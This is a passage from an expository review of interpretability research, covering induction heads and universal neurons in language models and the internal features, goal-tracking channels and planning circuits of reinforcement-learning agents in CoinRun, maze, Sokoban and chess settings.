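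Most heads in the one-layer models copied tokens. When such a head attended to a token, it raised that token's score in places where the token could plausibly come next. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model did this. The tables also revealed a kind of error. A head that uses the earlier word "keep" to predict both "in mind" and "at bay" must also raise the scores of "in bay" and "at mind", because its effect is the product of two parts, one pairing "keep" with "in" or "at" and the other pairing "keep" with "mind" or "bay".

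But each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to knowing how a large database works without being able to hold its contents in mind. A standard transformer also has MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of its parameters. Researchers can't multiply these layers out in the same way because each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and the group had little success finding neurons they could interpret.

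Gurnee and colleagues later interpreted part of the MLP weights by multiplying a neuron's output weights by $W_U$, which estimates the neuron's direct effect on each token's score. One neuron in GPT-2 raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Other neurons lower the scores of a set of related tokens, such as those that contain an opening bracket. The method works best near the end of the network, where few later layers can change the result.

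### How an induction head works

The best-known circuit from this work continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the text so far is "red fox ran red", with one token per word. A model that has noticed the pattern should predict "fox". In a two-layer model, two heads cooperate to do this:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward. The stream at "fox" now also contains the information "preceded by red", and the stream at "ran" contains "preceded by fox".
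2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "red", with the "preceded by" information at every earlier position. It matches at "fox", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds, which raises the score of "fox" as the next token.

If there is no match, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect. The second step depends on weights from both layers. Ignoring other contributions, the attraction between the current token $t_i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

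$$t_i^{\top}\;W_E^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\,W_E\;t_{j-1}$$

where $t_{j-1}$ is the token just before position $j$, and the numbers in brackets are the layers. The circuit works if this multiplied-out table has large values wherever the two tokens are the same.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. This test resembles the one of curve neurons on artificial drawings, because the random tokens remove everything that usually accompanies a repeated phrase.

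They also checked the weights. A table that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. They had picked these heads for their strong connections to the previous-token head, which could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. The measure is imperfect because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

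This account leaves out paths in which information passes through two attention heads in turn, the second copying what the first has copied. The researchers tested how much this omission mattered, which was not done for InceptionV1's car diagram. When they removed the contribution of all such paths, the two-layer model's predictions got only slightly worse.

The induction circuit contains no fixed distances except the single step back in the first layer, so it works wherever the earlier phrase occurs. Elhage and colleagues reported that large models also form many induction heads, built on previous-token heads in the same way. Reading weights therefore works in language models too, but it has worked much better for attention than for neurons, which circuits researchers studied first.

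### Superposition and merged cases

Language models probably rely on superposition even more than InceptionV1 does. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and a similar number of later neurons will read from it. The neurons therefore can't each have their own dimension, but this count doesn't establish how many separate features they carry, since several neurons may carry the same one.

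The distribution of neurons' activations suggests that most neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that detects one rare thing should be inactive nearly all the time and occasionally very active. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the small minority of neurons that recurred across training runs. The inputs to the other neurons usually followed a bell curve, as expected if each neuron combined many unrelated influences. This evidence is indirect, because a neuron that tracked one smoothly varying property could also produce a bell curve.

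It is less clear whether language models also contain unions over cases, like the one for dog heads in InceptionV1. The nearest example is a neuron that responds to several tokens for the same common word. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "on" and "On", each with and without a leading space. A neuron that responds to all four has merged four cases, and Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that respond to a particular word. However, some near-duplicate neurons respond to the four versions differently. Gurnee and colleagues also classified these neurons by their activations and did not check whether separate pathways join in the weights, as they do in the dog-head circuit. The four tokens might also have similar embeddings, which would leave little for a circuit to merge.

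Some patterns in GPT-2 have no known counterpart in the InceptionV1 case studies. One neuron in the last layer has large output weights that barely favour any token over another. When Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation, a rescaling step at the end of the network shrank the differences between the token scores, which made the model less certain. A neuron in the previous layer has nearly opposite output weights and makes the model more certain. Other neurons can switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text, where there is almost nothing to copy.

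### Neurons that recur across training runs

To measure how many neurons recur, Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the copies and looked for each neuron's most strongly correlated partner in each of the other four. A high correlation might only reflect the large number of candidates, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. A neuron's score is its average advantage over this baseline:

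$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\big(r_{i,m}-\tilde r_{i,m}\big)$$

Here $r_{i,m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and its best match in copy $m$, and $\tilde r_{i,m}$ is the same correlation after mixing. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. These figures look far lower than those for retrained copies of AlexNet, but Li and colleagues tested the AlexNet neurons using plain correlations with one other copy, which is a much easier test to pass.

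The universal neurons were mostly easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Others respond to the previous token, to a position in the text, to grammatical properties such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. The universal neurons also tended to have large weights. Because training penalised large weights, this suggests that these neurons are important to how the model works.

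The models' individual neurons mostly didn't match, but neurons with similar effects tended to appear at similar depths. In all five copies of the medium GPT-2, neurons that raise the scores of a particular set of tokens became more common after about the halfway point of the network. Near the very end, neurons that lower such scores outnumbered them. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

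In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the small GPT-2 through training. They counted matches separately for each pair of copies instead of averaging over all four. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.7% a quarter of the way through training, 5.6% at the halfway point and 5.7% at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one of these points remained so at the next. The shares depend heavily on the cut-off. At three quarters, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 doubled the share to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6 cut the share to 2.4%.

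Nandan and colleagues also found that silencing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while silencing the others changed them very little. They describe the others as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. It would be extraordinary if silencing that many neurons hardly affected a model, so this result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so a few neurons that process individual tokens may account for much of the difference.

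### A transformer and a model without attention

Matching single neurons misses features that are spread over several neurons, so *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared sparse autoencoder features from the transformer Pythia-160M and from Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. For each new token, Mamba mixes the last few tokens with a small convolution and then updates a running state of fixed size.

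Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they recorded the correlation with its best match anywhere in Mamba. They then repeated the search with a second copy of Pythia, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the first copy:

| What Pythia's features were compared with | Average best correlation |
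|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained with another random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues found that changing the architecture lowered the average similarity between matched features by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Two autoencoders trained on the same model did not fully agree either, so much of the mismatch comes from the method. Comparing the models' neurons directly showed almost no similarity, which supports the view that neurons are the wrong unit for such comparisons. Matching features also lay at similar relative depths. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a feature in Pythia's fourth layer was most likely to match one around Mamba's eighth.

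More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but most of these were simple features that respond to a single token. Both models use the same tokens and were trained on the same text, so they would almost inevitably share such features. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples, which would lower the correlation. That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.5 could also come from two related features that do different things, like the fur and dog detectors in image models. Choosing the best match from nearly 590,000 candidates also tends to raise the correlation, especially for features that rarely fire.

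Wang and colleagues also examined how the components connect and reported that Mamba's induction circuits are similar in structure to those in transformers, except that Mamba often writes information about a token into its running state one position late. The small convolution causes this delay. In the "red fox" example, the first "red" would enter the state at "fox". The delay seems to serve the same function as the previous-token head, in which case the two architectures implement the same algorithm with different components.

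There is some evidence that Mamba stores knowledge differently from GPT-2. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) disturbed the parts of Mamba-130M and the small GPT-2 that seemed to matter for nine kinds of fact, such as capital cities. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the correct answer more surprising. It rose by 46% to 475% in Mamba, while in GPT-2 the change ranged from a fall of 45% to a rise of 22%. The disturbance may not have been equally severe in the two models, since Mohan and colleagues classified 668 of Mamba's 768 dimensions as sensitive. Even if it was, the difference would be compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because two models can have similar features and depend on them to different degrees.

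### One task in three model families

Induction is a simple operation that helps with almost any text. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) asked whether language models also share circuits for more specific tasks. Xu compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE has a similar design to OLMo, but each token passes through only 8 of the 64 "experts" in each MLP layer.

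One of the four tasks was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". Researchers had already traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. It includes previous-token heads, heads that attend to the repeated name and suppress it, and "name-mover" heads that attend to the other name and copy it. Xu looked for heads with the same attention patterns in each model, replaced their outputs with an average, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same to random heads from the same layers.

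Silencing the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy from 90% to about 8%, but raised OLMo's by 6 percentage points and OLMoE's by 26. OLMo depended most on the heads that suppress the repeated name, and OLMoE on the name-mover heads.

The other tasks were to give a later year than the one in the sentence, to continue a series such as the days of the week, and to recall which of two people lives in which city. The table lists the group of heads that Xu identified as most important, with the change in accuracy in percentage points. Heads are "task-specific" if they attend to the position the task seems to require.

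| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | previous-token (−82) | name-suppressing (−32) | name-mover (−18) |
| Later year | task-specific (−69) | none above 1 point | previous-token (−6) |
| Next in series | task-specific (−38) | task-specific (−81) | previous-token (−58) |
| City | task-specific, after filtering (−16) | previous-token (−32) | previous-token (−38) |

Xu concluded that the procedure carries over from model to model but the circuit it finds does not, so researchers must search again in each new model. Xu overstates this slightly by claiming that no two of the 12 results share a main circuit with a similar effect, because OLMo and OLMoE both depended mainly on previous-token heads for the city task, with similar drops in accuracy. The result for OLMo on the series task is also less specific than it looks, because silencing random heads in the same layer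 lowered accuracy by 58 points on average.

Each model came from a single training run, so the differences might be due to chance rather than model family, as they were in Chughtai and colleagues' small networks. Xu also found that the small GPT-2, the model in which researchers first described the circuit, preferred the correct name only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. The test sentences may therefore differ in some important way from the original ones.

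The study is most convincing as a warning against inferring what a head does from its attention pattern. In Pythia, Xu first picked five heads for the city task because they attended to the correct city. Silencing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the text, and their attention to the city was a side effect. Accuracy fell only when Xu excluded heads of this kind and silenced the next best candidates. The same filtering did not work in the other two models.

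All three models contained previous-token and induction heads, but they differed in which tasks depended on those heads, much as the Clock and Pizza networks differed in how they used their circles. This would also reconcile Xu's results with those of Wang and colleagues, who found many shared features and one shared circuit. A catalogue of common parts could help someone inspect a new model, but it wouldn't show which parts the model uses for a given task.

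### The same question about a picture and a text

Models that accept both pictures and text allow a direct comparison within one network. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three such models on five tasks, each with a picture version and a text version. In the counting task, the model was given either a picture of several objects or a list of their names, and was asked how many were bananas. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects in a scene, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

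For each version, Nikankin and colleagues used a gradient-based form of patching to score every attention head and every MLP neuron at each position. They built a circuit by adding the highest-scoring components until it reproduced more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. The circuits contained an average of 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures. The researchers measured the overlap between the two circuits on a scale where 0 is the overlap of random circuits and 1 is perfect overlap.

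The overlap averaged 18% but varied along the prompt. It was close to zero where the model processed the picture or list, 12% where it processed the question and 38% at the last position, where it produced the answer. The low overlap for the question is surprising, because its wording was almost the same in both versions.

The two circuits could do the same things even though their components differ. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the text circuit with the corresponding parts of the picture circuit, and the reverse. When they replaced the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, the circuits worked nearly as well as before. For the components that process the picture or list, using the other circuit's components worked no better than using random ones.

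At a large scale, this arrangement somewhat resembles a union over cases, because the model processes two kinds of input separately and then answers using partly the same components. But the question-processing parts look more like two copies of one function than pathways that merge. The overlap figures may also be too low, because repeated searches for the same circuit can disagree, as Żukowska and colleagues found in a vision transformer. The overlap between repeated searches on text alone would be a more realistic maximum than 1.

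The comparison begins after a separate image encoder has turned the picture into token-like inputs, so any curve detectors would probably be in the encoder, outside the circuits being compared. It shows how one language model answers from two kinds of input, but provides little evidence about whether an image classifier and a language model have similar circuits. The multimodal neurons in CLIP can't be used to answer that question either, because they respond to written words only as part of a picture.

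Nikankin and colleagues used their results to explain why the models usually did better with text. The activations for a picture gradually became more like those for the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after the model had already passed much of the information on to the question. The researchers therefore inserted the picture's activations from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model again. Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the gap. They chose the best of many pairs of layers, so the gain would probably be smaller on new tasks. The same procedure helped text less in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

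## Evidence from reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and chooses an action. Some actions bring a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. The network's policy is the output that gives each action a probability. Many agents also have a value function, an output that estimates how much reward is still to come.

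Many of these agents process images with convolutional layers similar to those of InceptionV1, so they are a closer test of the original claims than language models are. They differ from classifiers in their data and objective. A classifier has to name what is in a photograph, while an agent only needs to detect things that affect what it should do next.

### Objects in a platform game

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun. The player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava pits to reach a coin at the end of the level, and the game generates each level's layout at random. The network has five convolutional layers. It takes one 64×64-pixel frame at a time as input and has no memory, so the game shows the player's speed in two small squares in the top left corner. The coin is the only reward, so the value function in effect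 estimates the chance of completing the level. After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

Feature visualisation, the main tool several of the researchers had used on InceptionV1, failed on this agent. Beyond the first layer it produced only featureless clouds of colour. Changing the settings, adding noise to the frames and retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork made no noticeable difference. The researchers suspected that the agent recognised objects from small configurations of pixels, a shortcut that works on frames from the game but behaves unpredictably on other images.

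They therefore looked for features that mattered to the value function. Let $a$ be the activations of a layer and $F$ the function that turns them into a value. Each activation's contribution is

$$a\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying item by item. The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual levels. Suppose the value rises with the activation of a coin detector until that activation reaches 1, then stays flat, and the actual activation is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, which would suggest that the coin made no difference. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the full contribution of 1.

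The researchers computed these contributions for a few thousand frames and used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce them to a few directions, most of them close to a single channel. They labelled each direction by looking at the patches of frames that activated it most. In the third convolutional layer they found directions for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and several other objects.

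The coin feature also responded to the speed square in the corner when the player was running right at full speed. These two unrelated meanings could be told apart by position, because coins never appeared in the left half of the frame. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that resembled a coin raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98% for a single frame.

### Making the agent blind to an object

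To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers could no longer use a chosen feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$. When $v$ is almost a single channel, this is almost the same as disconnecting that channel. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed:

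| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit greatly increased failures caused by the object it targeted and left failures caused by the other object almost unchanged. This is a double dissociation, which has not yet been shown for the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, probably because enemies can turn around.

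The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Buzzsaws caused failure in 12.76% of levels after the edit, about 40% of the 32.20% rate when they were truly invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this share to at most about 50% before it harmed other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The test does not show how the earlier layers build the detector.

### The diversity hypothesis

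The third layer was much easier to interpret than the others. Its features locate objects, and the layout of objects is what the game randomises. The game has few visual textures, and features in the early layers seemed to be mostly memorised colour patterns. It also has only a few simple rules, and features in the later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

This led Hilton and colleagues to the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a particular level, such as textures or objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They reasoned that a feature has to be general to be interpretable, and that training does not favour general features if the network can memorise the data instead.

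To test this, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were, without being told the number. The table averages the two agents' results and the four sets of ratings:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
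| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels. In one such agent, the estimated value rose smoothly as the level went on, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features responded mainly to irrelevant objects in the background.

The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels an agent was trained on from how smoothly the value rose, and they stopped rating agents once the trend seemed clear. Even so, every rating for agents trained on 30,000 levels or more was at least 70%, and every rating for those trained on 300 or 1,000 levels was below 23%. The trend is probably real for this game, though Hilton and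 colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Readable object features in an agent trained on only a few levels would count against the "only if" half of the hypothesis, and unreadable features in an agent that had to detect objects in many varied levels would count against the "if" half. Researchers would need to decide in advance how much diversity is enough, or a supporter could always reply that the data were not diverse enough. This difficulty already came up with the random artwork, which made the frames more varied without making feature visualisation work. Hilton and colleagues suggested that diversity may need to be judged against what the task requires, which is reasonable but makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

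Diversity and generalisation also changed together in the experiment. Researchers could test which of the two matters by examining the features of an agent that was trained on few levels but generalised well for some other reason, such as a penalty on large weights.

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000 in several games. The gap between training and test performance shrank as the number of levels rose, which supports the link between diversity and generalisation, but the study did not measure interpretability.

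*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with varied layouts but with the coin always on the right. Going right and getting the coin therefore earned the same reward in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent collected it in only 59% of levels. This shows that a network can have a readable coin detector even if the agent doesn't reliably pursue coins.

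### Channels that track a goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a similar ambiguity by examining the network's internals. The agent, trained by other researchers, has 15 convolutional layers and searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

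The agent's choice of route was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes split, was right 82.4% of the time.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels they examined about halfway through the network were active where the cheese was. If these channels represent only the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change the agent's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the agent should behave as if the cheese had moved. In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decisive square in 40% of cases when the positions differed and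 in 11% when they matched. The channels mainly carry the cheese's position, but the changes when the positions matched show that they also carry other information.

The researchers then changed a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they took the probability of each step on the direct path to the target and computed the geometric mean:

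$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

For three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216 and the score is its cube root, 0.6. In 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means that the agent would go straight to the target only about 1% of the time.

Moving the actual cheese steered the agent better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese outside these channels. Control was weakest for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as part of a circuit, but these experiments changed activations without tracing the weights that produce them.

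The cheese channels do not fit the diversity hypothesis well, because they track cheese throughout the maze even though training placed it in only one corner. Convolution may explain this, since a detector learned in one corner also works in the others. An architecture can apparently provide some of the generality that would otherwise require varied data.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied Sokoban agents that use a design called DRC, a convolutional network with memory. Its three layers run for three steps, called ticks, before each move. The agent has no built-in simulator of the game and is not told to plan.

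Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. These are simple classifiers that predict a chosen property from a weighted sum of activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

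A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the activations at the start of the long route. In the last layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. It made the agent push a box along the long route in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% for random directions. The intervention on box pushing worked less well in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random directions.

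The agent's plans also improved when it had more time before acting. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more and more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from these pauses at about the time probes could first decode its plans reliably.

### How the weights build a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later analyzed the weights of another DRC agent, whose input is a picture of the board instead of a list of its contents. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and could label 75. Of these, 59 were "path channels", most of which represent movement in one direction. If the "push box right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there.

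The network builds and carries out a plan as follows:

1. Weights that detect boxes, targets and the player activate path channels on or next to them.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker weights let the path turn, so it mostly turns when it cannot continue straight.
3. Walls and targets add negative values to the path channels, which stop the path from going further.
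4. At a dead end, the extension weights carry the negative values back along the path. The path fades, and an alternative can take over.
5. Where two short-term paths compete for a square, their channels inhibit each other until the stronger one wins.
6. The agent's own movement channels copy the plan for the box, shifted to the square where the player must stand. Further channels pick out the next move and pass it to the output.

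If a box is on square 2 of an empty row and the target is on square 7, the "push right" channel first becomes active at square 2 and at square 6, just before the target. One extension adds squares 3 and 5, and the next adds square 4, where the two halves meet. Searching from both ends takes two extensions here instead of the four needed from one end.

A separate set of long-term channels stores pushes for later. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, these channels hold the second push until the first is over.

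The first step was easier to interpret than in InceptionV1 because the layers that process the picture have no ReLU between them. The researchers could therefore multiply those layers' weights together exactly, except at the edges of the board.

### Testing the Sokoban account

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

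They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 99.7% of the time with the channels closest to the output, 86.3% with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels. Probes from earlier work scored 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Editing channels was clearly better than using probes for the agent's movements, but the margins of error overlap for boxes.

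To test backtracking, the researchers turned the negative values at a dead end positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same edit stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to short-term channels also using negative values for other purposes, such as choosing between paths.

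In the most convincing test, editing the network's weights fixed a failure. The agent had trained on 10×10 boards and could not solve a zigzag level larger than 15×15, because the activations along its path faded with distance. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25. Hilton and colleagues had asked whether editing could improve a model and not only degrade it, and in this case it did. The repair has limits, since multiplying by 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on one 40×40 level.

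Path channels and extension weights also appeared in four more networks trained from other random seeds, and competition between directions was clear in most of them. This evidence comes closer than the image-model comparisons to Olah and colleagues' standard for universality, because it covers both features and the weights between them. But all five networks have the same design and play the same game, and an automatic procedure with only moderate accuracy chose the channels to compare.

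Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan. They nevertheless call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. There is good evidence that the network searches, but its goal is less clear. Training penalised every step, yet when the researchers planted a 13-step path and a 7-step path in the network's memory, each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. The network does not represent the length of routes, and normally finds short ones because they connect first.

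### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they studied the network alone. It is a transformer that treats each square as a token, so it is further from InceptionV1 than the other agents are. Because it learned by imitating the results of searches with an earlier version, it is only indirectly a product of reinforcement learning.

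The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The best line in each includes Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move, called the third move. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should affect its choice of the first. The researchers tested this by patching in activations from a slightly altered position. Patching that square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

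One attention head often moved information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Deleting that connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, far more than deleting all the head's other connections together. Other heads attend along the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight. Removing their information about the moves the piece could make after the third move reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

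Choosing puzzles that only the stronger network could solve is a fair way to find look-ahead, but it cannot show how often Leela looks ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's look-ahead depends strongly on the position. Leela could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and it considered several lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes puzzles on which learned preferences override look-ahead, so finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict the network's choice.

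### Comparison with image classifiers

The object detectors in the CoinRun network are the closest match to features in InceptionV1, but they are similar only in role. Like a wheel or car detector, each responds to one kind of object and supplies evidence to later layers. In earlier layers, the CoinRun network apparently relies on memorised colour patterns, whereas InceptionV1 has families of edge and curve detectors. Convolution alone evidently does not produce those families, and a plausible reason is that photographs require them and a game with a handful of textures does not. An agent trained in realistic three-dimensional scenes would be a better test of whether curve detectors recur under a different objective.

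The cheese channels are object detectors too, but the maze agent has to keep the cheese's position because that determines which way to go. InceptionV1, by contrast, averages each channel over all positions before its last layer, so its final scores depend only on how strongly a feature is present overall.

The method of reading weights carries over from image classifiers to the Sokoban network, along with some circuit motifs. Path channels for different directions inhibit each other, as the left-facing and right-facing dog-head pathways do. The extension weights for the four directions are roughly rotated copies of one pattern, like the weights of the curve family, although the Sokoban network favours some directions over others.

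The plans have no known counterpart in image classifiers. A curve detector responds to something in the picture, whereas a path channel represents what the agent will do, and because the agent has memory, the channel's activation can differ between two visits to the same board. Leela's network has no such memory and runs only once per move, like a classifier, yet it also represents future moves. The difference therefore probably comes from the task, because the value of a chess move depends on what follows it, while the label of a photograph does not depend on what the classifier does next.
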